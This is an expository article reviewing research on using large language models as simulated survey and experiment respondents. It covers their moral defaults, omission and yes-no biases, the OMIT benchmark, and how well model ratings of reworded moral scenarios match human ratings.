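# Moral and political assumptions in large language models, and how they distort simulated human judgement

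## How language models are used in place of people, and what a moral default is

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on a large body of text to predict which word comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since a model can continue almost any text, it can also answer a questionnaire, and from about 2022 researchers began using models in place of people. Models now answer opinion surveys, serve as subjects in psychology experiments, decide mock court cases, play the role of governments in war games and populate small artificial societies. Researchers use the term "simulated respondent" for a model prompted to answer as a person would, and "silicon sample" or "synthetic sample" for a set of them.

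A normative default is the moral or political judgement that a model tends to give when nothing in the prompt asks for a particular one. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) found such defaults in a simple game where one player chooses between ways of dividing money. With no instruction about what to value, some models picked the division with the largest total, while others tended to pick the one that paid the chooser most. If such a default persists when the model is told to answer as a retired farmer or a young nurse, it shifts every simulated person's answers in the same direction. Researchers can detect this shift only by comparing the simulated answers with a human baseline, meaning real people's answers to the same questions.

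### How a simulated respondent is made

Horton and colleagues also give a compact example of the usual procedure, which combines a persona prompt, a scenario and a question. The persona prompt tells the model whom to answer as. They used six short political ones, ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". The scenario came from a survey that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1986. A hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15, and on the morning after a snowstorm it raises the price to $20. The question asked for a rating on a four-point scale from very unfair to completely fair. Horton and colleagues also varied the new price ($16, $20, $40 or $100) and collected 100 answers from GPT-4 for each of the 24 combinations of persona and price.

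Each prompt is repeated 100 times because a model can answer it differently each time. For each next word, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software randomly draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. The 100 answers show roughly how probable each answer is. The hope is that the spread of answers given under the prompt "You are a socialist" resembles the spread among 100 socialists, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. In about half of the 24 combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times.

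The last step is to compare the simulated answers with the human ones. About 82% of Kahneman's respondents called the $20 price unfair or very unfair. The left-leaning personas always gave one of those answers, while the conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant. Whether the simulation matches the 82% therefore depends on the mix of socialist and libertarian personas, and the original survey recorded little about its respondents except that they were Canadians from Toronto and Vancouver and about half were men. A human baseline records the answers of particular people at a particular time, sometimes with little information about who they were.

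Personas can include much more than a political label. Some researchers give the model a dozen facts about a real survey participant, and others build a digital twin, a simulated respondent based on one real person's earlier answers or on an interview with that person.

### The early proposals

Three papers, which first circulated between August 2022 and January 2023, set out the case for all this. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, thousands of first-person backstories assembled from real participants in American election surveys: their race, age, party, churchgoing and so on. They then had the model complete a sentence saying whom this person had voted for. They knew that the people who write on the internet are not the electorate, and they proposed a correction:

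P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The sum runs over all the backstories. The second factor, how common each kind of person is, comes from a representative survey, so the model's skewed picture of the population doesn't affect the result. The first factor, how a person of that kind votes, still comes from the model.

The simulated votes matched the survey fairly well. The simulated Republican share was 39.1% for 2012, against 40.4% among survey participants, and 43.2% for 2016, against 47.7%. Simulated and real votes agreed 97% of the time among strong partisans, but only 53% of the time among pure independents in 2020, barely better than chance. The result for independents deserves more weight than it received in the paper, because a persona that already includes the voter's party leaves little for the model to infer. A normative default distorts the first factor in the formula,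 and reweighting the population cannot correct that.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) simulated experiments rather than surveys. They ran four classic studies on simulated participants who had only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson": a bargaining game; a test of confusing sentences; Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks; and a test of whether the average of many guesses is more accurate than a single guess. The larger models reproduced the known findings in the first three.

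Horton and colleagues supplied the theory by comparing language models to *Homo economicus*, the imaginary, perfectly rational person economists have long reasoned with. They argued that a language model could serve as *Homo silicus*, an equally artificial person whom researchers can place in any situation they can describe in words. They recommended using it to try out experiments cheaply before running them, but held that the results would still need to be confirmed with real people. Argyle and colleagues proposed a similar use, and one of their studies cost $29 in model fees.

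### Where a default could come from

Developers train a model in two stages, and either could introduce a default. The first produces a base model, which only predicts text. It learns the opinions, arguments and habits expressed in its training text, in roughly the proportions they appear there. People who publish their views differ from those who don't, and may not act as they write. Developers then filter and weight the text by criteria they seldom disclose. If most of the remaining text on a question favours one position, the model's likeliest continuation will too, without anyone intending it. The text also includes much of published social science, so a model may reproduce a famous finding because it learned the result from the paper.

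In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on example answers and adjust it toward answers that human raters or other models have scored highly. Each score reflects a judgement about what makes a good answer. If raters prefer caution, the model will learn to be cautious with users, and it may stay cautious when asked to simulate a reckless nineteen-year-old. Post-training also makes persona prompts work better, because it teaches the model to follow instructions. The next section covers the evidence on which stage causes particular biases.

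### Endorsing, advising and predicting

Suppose someone asks a model whether an employee should report a colleague's theft. The answer could express what the model itself endorses, what it would advise this user to do, or what it predicts people in general would do. Here, a model "endorses" the option it gives when it has to choose, whether or not it believes anything. Studies often mix up these three kinds of answer, which can differ widely.

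In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested both which positions models endorse and how they advise users. They put 220 contested questions to six recent models, first requiring a choice between two opposing answers. Then, in a fresh conversation, they posed as a user who leaned toward one side and wanted help thinking it through. On the 50 public policy questions, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B each reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies to this user. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of those questions and Sonnet on 4%, a difference that a study of advice alone would have missed. Of the other four models, Grok 4.6 pressed its own side on users, while GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly went along with whatever the user already thought.

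In the same experiment, the researchers also asked for the best case for a given side. All six models argued either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of the side they had picked themselves. This is somewhat encouraging for simulation, because it shows that a model can set its position aside when the instruction is clear. But arguing a side well is a different skill from knowing how many people hold it.

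*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) studies how language models predict human behaviour. It describes a witness to a crime, varying the seriousness of the crime and the witness's closeness to the culprit, from stranger to family member. Each description ends with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" The study sent 1,296 prompts to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini. When asked what is right, every model favoured reporting in the typical condition more than 90% of the time. The models predicted much less reporting when asked what people do, and less still when the culprit was a friend or relative. For example, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend's burglary but that people do not report it.

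When the models were asked what they themselves would do, their answers stayed close to their moral verdicts and differed from their predictions of what people would do. A simulation needs the prediction, but a persona prompt normally addresses the model as "you" and asks for a decision. The study used no personas, so it doesn't show how far a prompt such as "you are a 50-year-old mechanic" would move the answer from the moral verdict toward the prediction.

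### Differing from people and being wrong

A gap between a model's answers and a human baseline does not show that the model has made a moral mistake. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, use a standard example from psychology in which most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, though the two are the same. A model that treated them alike would be more consistent than people, and for that reason would give a hospital the wrong forecast of how patients will react to a leaflet.

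Aher and colleagues found the same thing in their fourth experiment. They asked simulated participants for quantities that few people know, such as the melting point of aluminium, and with the newer models most participants gave exactly the right figure, 660 degrees centigrade. Aher and colleagues chose the neutral word "distortion" for a systematic difference of this sort, and they point out that some distortions are welcome. A teacher, for example, may well prefer a model with less gender bias than the public has. But removing a human bias does not make a model neutral. Dentella and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve and hit one instead. Staying on course and swerving are both moral choices.

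The human answers used for comparison can also be skewed. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four inexpensive, widely used models with the top-voted replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit forum about relationships. On the 153 posts where at least 70% of the qualifying replies leaned toward leaving the partner, the models recommended leaving about half as often as the forum did. But voters on the forum reward blunt advice, and friends or family would probably be milder. van Nuenen therefore uses the forum as a baseline for measuring divergence, not as a moral standard.

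Much of the literature is less careful. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of models and found that 52 scored answers against a reference verdict. Only 10 asked whether an answer fell within the range that reasonable people could defend. They object that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so there may be no correct verdict to match. This objection is strong when the goal is to judge moral competence, but much weaker for simulation, where the whole aim is to match people, including those whose views are confused or unattractive.

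### How a simulation fails

A simulated sample can have the wrong average, the wrong spread, or the wrong differences between groups. In an invented example that shows all three errors, 100 people under 40 and 100 people aged 40 or over respond to the statement "A worker who finds a close friend stealing from their employer should report it", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a researcher simulates the same 200 people.

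| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People under 40 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 2.85 | 1.35 |
| People 40 and over | 10 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 3.35 | 1.31 |
| Simulated under 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 3.60 | 0.49 |
| Simulated 40 and over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 4.60 | 0.49 |

The simulation raises the average answer from 3.10 to 4.10, and the share of respondents who agree with the statement from 42.5% to 80%. The simulated answers also vary too little, which is called variance compression. Within each age group, the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, is less than half what it is among the people. 75 of the people disagree with the statement, but none of the simulated respondents do. The simulation also doubles the gap between the age groups, from half a point to a full point. In other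 cases a simulation might shrink or reverse such a gap.

Fixing one fault doesn't fix the others. Subtracting one point from every simulated answer makes the overall average exactly right, but the missing disagreement and the exaggerated age gap remain. Summary scores can also hide faults. A constant shift doesn't change a correlation, so simulated averages could all be too high even with a correlation as strong as the near-perfect one that Dillion and colleagues reported for moral ratings, which a later section examines.

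The same faults appear when simulated respondents are compared with real ones. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 respondents, each based on the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. They then compared each simulated respondent's answers to 15 attitude questions with that participant's own. The models shifted the answers by different amounts, and sometimes exaggerated and sometimes muted the differences between kinds of people. Among the real participants, the attributes in the persona accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. On the same scale, variation due to the persona was 62% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The simulated respondents gave roughly the answer typical of their profile, which real people mostly do not do. Repeated runs restored only 12% of the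 individual variation that the persona left unexplained.

The sampling step may be part of the reason. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. A similar gap appeared on 100 American survey questions. When they pooled the answers of simulated individuals, 46% of answers would have had to move to another option to match the real results, compared with 22% when they asked for the overall distribution. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result fits the distinction between a model's own answer and its prediction of other people's. It also suggests that the usual procedure fails to draw out some of what the model has learned about how people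 disagree.

### Why the model and its date matter

An experiment on one language model rarely supports a claim about language models in general. Aher and colleagues found implausibly exact guesses in ChatGPT and GPT-4 but apparently not in earlier GPT models, and they suspected that the cause was the training meant to make newer models truthful. Further training can add or remove a default, so an old result may overstate or understate the defaults of newer models. Horton and colleagues ran their first experiments on versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The February 2026 revision of their paper puts those results in an appendix and uses newer models for the main experiments. Some of these models strongly favour whichever option the prompt presents as the status quo, while others hardly do.

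Results also depend on more than which model is used. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices that researchers make: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much demographic detail the persona contains, and how the survey scale is presented to the model. Two teams with the same question could reach different answers by differing on any one of these choices. Newer models have not closed the gap with people, at least as of August 2026, when *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reported that samples from GPT 5.4 still diverged meaningfully from human samples under both of two sampling methods.

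## Moral dilemmas: a preference for inaction and for the answer "no"

People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that this bias was stronger in language models than in people. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question asked, so rewording a dilemma could reverse their decision. People barely showed this yes-no bias. A simulation built on such a model would therefore exaggerate people's preference for inaction and add a bias towards answering "no".

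### Models and people on the same dilemmas

In the first of their four studies, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 problems to 285 people from a representative American sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, which set a person's own interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. Some prompts asked the models for advice, and others asked them to answer as a research participant. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the biases persisted across prompting methods, so telling a model to answer as a participant did not remove them.

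In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the people did. Rule-following can't be the whole explanation, because Dolan reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would have broken a rule. Following rules would explain inaction only where a rule forbids the act, as rules against killing and lying do.

In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than the people, but almost entirely in cases where altruism required no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before. This suggests a preference for inaction rather than general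 generosity. A researcher who used these models to simulate charitable donations might get roughly the human rate for a new charity but badly overestimate how many existing donors would keep giving.

### One dilemma in four wordings

If a model answers "no" to "Do you intervene?", it may be avoiding action or it may just favour the word "no". The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas to tell these apart. An example from 404 Media shows how this works. You have an important call, and your roommate has a serious problem and needs your help. In one version you are already on the call, so helping means breaking off what you are doing. In the other you are already sitting with your roommate when the call is about to start, so helping means staying where you are. Each version can end in either of two questions:

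| | Situation | Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Act, and help | Refrain, and don't help |
| 2 | On the call | Do you stay on the call? | Refrain, and don't help | Act, and help |
| 3 | With your roommate | Do you stay and help? | Refrain, and help | Act, and don't help |
| 4 | With your roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | Act, and don't help | Refrain, and help |

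Across the four wordings, someone who cares only about helping answers yes, no, yes, no, while someone who always carries on with what they are doing answers no, yes, yes, no. A respondent with only a yes-no bias answers "no" all four times, which means abandoning the roommate in wordings 1 and 3 and helping in 2 and 4.

Real answers mix all three patterns, but comparing the four wordings still separates them. A hypothetical model might answer "yes" to the four wordings 20%, 50%, 70% and 10% of the time, in that order. It would refrain from acting in 80%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its answers, an average of 72.5%. On average, it would answer "no" 62.5% of the time and help 57.5% of the time. Compared with an even split, it would lean toward inaction by 22.5 percentage points, toward "no" by 12.5 and toward helping by 7.5.

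If a researcher used only wordings 1 and 4, which ask about acting, answering "no" would mean refraining, and the model would appear to refrain 85% of the time. That is 35 points above an even split, the sum of the 22.5-point bias toward inaction and the 12.5-point bias toward "no". With only wordings 2 and 3, where refraining takes a "yes", the second bias would be subtracted from the first, and the model would appear to lean toward inaction by only 10 points.

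Using reworded dilemmas of this kind, Cheung and colleagues again found omission bias, along with a bias toward answering "no" in most of the models. GPT-4o seems to have been the exception, because an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, excludes it by name from the finding about "no". The third study, with 491 people, used everyday problems adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. It compared questions about doing something with questions about not doing it. 404 Media reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. The biases therefore don't depend on the extreme situations that philosophers often use.

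### The pull toward "no" in newer models

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put the dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues to ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 1.35 million calls. In the basic test, Huang asked a model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it. A consistent respondent who says "no" to one question should say "yes" to the other. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always said "no" to both, so it endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when that required a "yes" than when it required a "no".

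Such a gap could come from the word "no", from its place on the page or from a real tendency not to affirm anything. The usual instruction, "Answer only with yes or no", prints "no" last. Huang reversed the order in half the prompts and found that the word accounted for 70 of the 91 points and the position for the other 21. Other prompts had the model answer with a letter, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied which letter stood for which answer. With these prompts, Sonnet 4.5 showed no reliable preference for the negative verdict, though it favoured the letter B whichever verdict B stood for. The model's "no" therefore came mostly from a bias towards the word, and it would be a mistake to read it as moral disapproval.

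GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models tested, seemed close to balanced when only one verb in the question changed, with a gap of 8 points between approving and opposing. Cheung and colleagues had made a larger change, replacing the whole question with one about the opposite course of action. In the closest available repeat of that test on newer models, Huang used whole questions in the same style on three models with reasoning off. All three still favoured "no", by 96 points for Sonnet 4.5, 94 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 35 for Luna.

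Reasoning before answering reduced bias in some models. It cut Sonnet 4.5's gap in the approve-oppose test by about 70 points, and Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had only small biases of every kind. But GPT-5.4 mini was nearly unbiased without reasoning and had a 19-point bias toward "yes" at the low reasoning setting. Researchers therefore can't assume that a newer model, or one that reasons more, is free of these biases.

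The effect also depends on the dilemma. Huang had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, to measure their position without using "yes" or "no". A model usually answered both questions consistently when it rated one course far above the other, but its answers depended on the wording when the ratings were close. This is awkward for simulation, because closely balanced questions are often the ones researchers most want to ask.

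The simplest remedy in the study was to drop the yes-no format. Huang asked 21 of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting to state their decisions in their own words, then used two other models to classify the replies. Both classifiers found the same clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and these decisions agreed well with the numerical ratings. Free text removes bias toward a particular answer word but can't remove omission bias, because a model can still prefer inaction when it answers in its own words.

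Language models also lean toward "no" on questions that aren't moral. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes, a habit researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for this habit in language models and instead found a lean toward "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B answers with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Those models were a generation old when the paper appeared. If people lean toward agreeing and simulated respondents lean toward "no", the two errors add up when their answers are compared.

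### The OMIT benchmark

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a test with 218 scenarios, compared with Cheung and colleagues' 13 moral dilemmas. Each scenario has two versions. In one scenario, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies badly injured on the road. A friend who knows how to put it down humanely is with you. In the action version, the question is whether you will have your friend euthanize the deer. In the omission version, your friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them. If you do nothing, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

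Each model answers the two versions in separate conversations, which gives four possible pairs of answers:

| Action version | Omission version | Result for the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Suffers in one version, dies in the other | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in one version, suffers in the other | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Dies in both | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Suffers in both | Consistent |

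With n standing for the number of scenarios in which both answers were readable, the three scores are:

Omission bias rate = (number of no-no pairs) / n

Action bias rate = (number of yes-yes pairs) / n

Frame-consistent rate = (number of yes-no pairs + number of no-yes pairs) / n

They always add up to one. Consistent pairs count equally whether the model's answers favor the deer's death or its survival, so the benchmark doesn't need a correct answer to the dilemma.

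To find difficult scenarios, Lee and colleagues started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection and had GPT-5 write the paired versions. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair as five kinds of moral philosopher: a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. Lee and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of the five consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. This selection raised the average omission bias rate across the eight models in the main test, which was 0.30 on the selected scenarios but about 0.17 on a random sample of all the valid ones. The rates below therefore describe behaviour on unusually contested dilemmas.

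The last column of the table gives the share of all answers that were "no", which is not one of the benchmark's own scores. A no-no pair contains two "no" answers, a consistent pair one and a yes-yes pair none, so the share is (1 + omission bias rate − action bias rate) / 2.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent | Share of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 | 77% |
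| Gemma 3 27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 | 42% |
| *Additional models* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.817 | 59% |
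| DeepSeek Chat | 0.220 | 0.018 | 0.762 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.853 | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.734 | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.252 | 0.023 | 0.725 | 61% |

In the main test, the omission bias rate ranged from 0.063 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.550 for Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion parameters. The larger model had the lower rate in all three families. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tested 45 models for other cognitive biases, also found that greater model size could reduce biased answers, by up to 39.5%. Lee and colleagues don't claim that larger models are always less biased, because models in the same family can differ in training as well as size.

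A low omission bias rate doesn't mean that a model is unaffected by the framing. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate in the main test, but it chose to act in both versions of 23% of the scenarios. Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 39 no-no pairs and one yes-yes pair, a clear tilt toward "no". Grok 4.3 had 26 no-no pairs and 32 yes-yes pairs. The framing changed its decision in about a quarter of the scenarios, but it showed no overall preference for inaction.

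A more serious limitation of the benchmark is that its two questions always ask whether the agent will act, like wordings 1 and 4 of the roommate dilemma, so inaction is always the answer "no". A model that ignored the scenarios and printed "no" every time would have an omission bias rate of 1. The score combines omission bias with a bias toward "no", and the data cannot separate them. The larger models' lower rates could therefore reflect less omission bias, a weaker bias toward "no", or both. Adding the questions "Will you let your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you leave your friend waiting?", where "yes" means inaction, would complete the design.

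Two models that also appear in the other experiments give some idea of how much yes-no bias matters. The earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper listed GPT-4o as an exception to the pull toward "no", and GPT-4o has almost no net tilt in OMIT either. That fits the idea that yes-no bias accounts for much of other models' scores. But Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to nearly everything in Huang's tests without reasoning, and it was still consistent in 82% of the OMIT scenarios. The two studies used different questions and dilemmas, so a yes-no bias measured with one set of questions can't simply be subtracted from scores on another.

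OMIT also has no human answers. It can rank models by how strongly the framing affects them, but it can't show whether any of them is more biased than people, which someone simulating people needs to know. The 2025 studies by Cheung and colleagues are still the better evidence on that question, although they tested older models.

### Can a prompt remove the bias?

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on the eight models in the main test. In one, they asked the model to think step by step before answering. In another, they asked it to state a general moral principle and then decide. In the other two, they asked it for a tentative answer first. Before giving its final answer, the model then had to argue for the opposite in one prompt, and imagine the same situation with the default reversed in the other.

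| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Think step by step | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| State a principle first | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
| Argue for the opposite | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Imagine the reversed case | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Step-by-step reasoning cut the average omission bias rate by more than half, but only about half of that reduction became consistent answers. The rest became action bias. For Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning lowered the consistent rate from 0.844 to 0.748. The average for the principle prompt obscures a large failure on Llama 3.1 8B, whose omission bias rate rose from 0.491 to 0.896. On the other seven models, this prompt did about as well as step-by-step reasoning.

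The worst result came from asking the model to imagine the reversed case, which nearly doubled the average rate. This is the most surprising result, because the prompt draws attention to the comparison that would expose the model's inconsistency. Lee and colleagues suggest that the tentative answer is the cause, because a model that writes "no" before reasoning goes on to justify it. Consistent with this, both harmful prompts began with a tentative answer and neither helpful prompt did. But the prompts also differed in other ways, and a small model may lose track of which of two opposite situations it has to judge. A fairer test would keep the reversed case and drop the tentative answer.

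The models' reasoning is also less reassuring than the averages. The study examined 517 cases in which a model had answered "no" twice without reasoning and then tried again step by step. The model used the language of moral principles in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 62% of those that flipped to "yes" twice, so it appealed to principle about as often when its answers changed without improving.

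People have some omission bias, so a prompt that eliminated it would leave simulated people with too little. Lee and colleagues did not tune any of these prompts to match human answers.

### Which stage of training produces the biases

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version that Meta released, and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The chat version had strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably arise in post-training. Maier told Dolan that the biases had, paradoxically, come from training a model toward what the company and its users considered good behaviour. Raters who judge one answer at a time and reward caution would not notice that the model also says "no" to the opposite question.

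The base model's lack of bias is weaker evidence than Centaur's, because a model that answered almost at random would also show no bias. Centaur and the chat version both started from that base model and received further training, but on different material, and only the chat version showed the biases.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They post-trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example answers, Tulu and Flan, running each combination three times with different random seeds. They then scored every trained model on 32 cognitive biases, comparing its answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias. The models' scores grouped more clearly by base model than by example set, which suggests that the biases come more from the base model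 than from the example answers. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on two shared sets of examples supported the same conclusion.

The two findings are largely compatible because they answer different questions. Cheung and colleagues asked when a bias becomes visible, and Itzhak and colleagues asked what determines which biases a finished assistant will have. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a latent bias, which a model acquires in its first stage of training, from the observed bias in its answers. For example, on one test of whether a believable conclusion sways the model's judgement of a valid argument, T5 scored −0.03 as a base model and 0.50 after its original post-training, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Neither base model showed much bias, but post-training brought out a strong effect in both, in opposite directions. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned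 LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also fits this account. It tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models for the Knobe effect, people's habit of calling a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one, and found it particularly after post-training.

Centaur is still hard to reconcile with this finding. If the base model largely fixed the biases, two models built from the same Llama model should have had similar biases, but they differed on omission and yes-no bias. The most likely reason is that Itzhak and colleagues compared a narrow range of training material. Tulu and Flan are both collections of instructions with good answers, so swapping one for the other is a modest change, while a record of what people chose in experiments is very different training material. They also didn't test training on ratings, the step that Maier suspects. And their conclusion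 concerns the overall pattern across 32 biases, so an individual bias could still depend mainly on post-training.

The evidence favours post-training as the immediate cause of these two biases, though the base model probably influences how strongly a given assistant shows them. That judgement rests on one family of models from 2024. A stronger test would swap the post-training data, including the ratings, between several base models and then give each resulting assistant the same dilemmas in all four wordings.

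## Reworded moral scenarios: does agreement with human ratings hold?

In 2023 Danica Dillion and three colleagues published a short paper on whether language models could replace human participants. They compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with average human ratings and found a very high correlation. The scenarios came from earlier psychology papers, and each described someone's behaviour in a sentence or so. The yes-no bias from the last section can't explain this agreement, because the answers were numbers on a scale. But the agreement might depend on the scenarios' exact wording, and later researchers tested this by changing a few words.

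### What the correlation measures

For each scenario, researchers average the human ratings and compare that average with the model's rating. If hᵢ is the human average for scenario i, mᵢ is the model's rating, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all scenarios, the correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

The correlation is 1 when the model's ratings rise in a perfectly straight line with people's, and 0 when there is no linear trend. It ignores constant shifts and differences in scale, because the calculation subtracts each set's mean and divides by its spread. A model could therefore rate every act twice as far from neutral as people do and still score 1. Averaging people's ratings first also hides disagreement between them. An act that everyone rates 0 has the same average as one that half of them rate −4 and the other half +4.

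Schröder and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with 30 of the scenarios and some newer models. Their scale ran from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated at 0.99 with the human averages, but differed from them by 0.9 points on average and were more extreme in 29 of the 30 scenarios.

The correlation could be that high partly because the scenarios were easy to sort into good and bad. The human averages formed two clusters, one near +3 for good acts and one near −3 for bad acts, with nothing between −1.9 and +2.4. On these 30 scenarios, a rater who gave every good act +4 and every bad act −4 would also reach a correlation of 0.99. The result shows that the model can tell good acts, such as rescuing a kitten, from bad ones, such as shaking a baby, which falls well short of reproducing human moral judgement.

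Published scenarios raise a further problem, which researchers call contamination. The training text may include the papers the scenarios came from, sometimes with tables of average ratings, and a model that had learned those ratings would do worse on unpublished scenarios. Even if the training text didn't include the ratings, it may have included the scenarios next to words that make the verdict obvious. A high correlation on published scenarios could therefore come from either kind of exposure or from a general ability to predict moral judgements.

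### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues therefore changed a few words in each of the 30 scenarios to alter its moral meaning. In one original scenario, a person campaigns for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners. In the new version, the prisoners are rightfully convicted. People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, but GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81.

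For the human baseline, 374 Americans each rated either the original scenarios or the reworded versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both sets ten times. The models' prompts included example scenarios with ratings, as in the 2023 paper.

| | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
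| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

All four models matched human ratings closely on the original scenarios but much less closely on the reworded ones. This may be because the rewording changed the models' ratings less than people's, as the last column shows. People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average, about five times as much as GPT-4o mini. Llama and Centaur changed theirs more than the two GPT models did, but only about half as much as people. Centaur's extra training on human answers gave it no clear advantage over the Llama model it started from.

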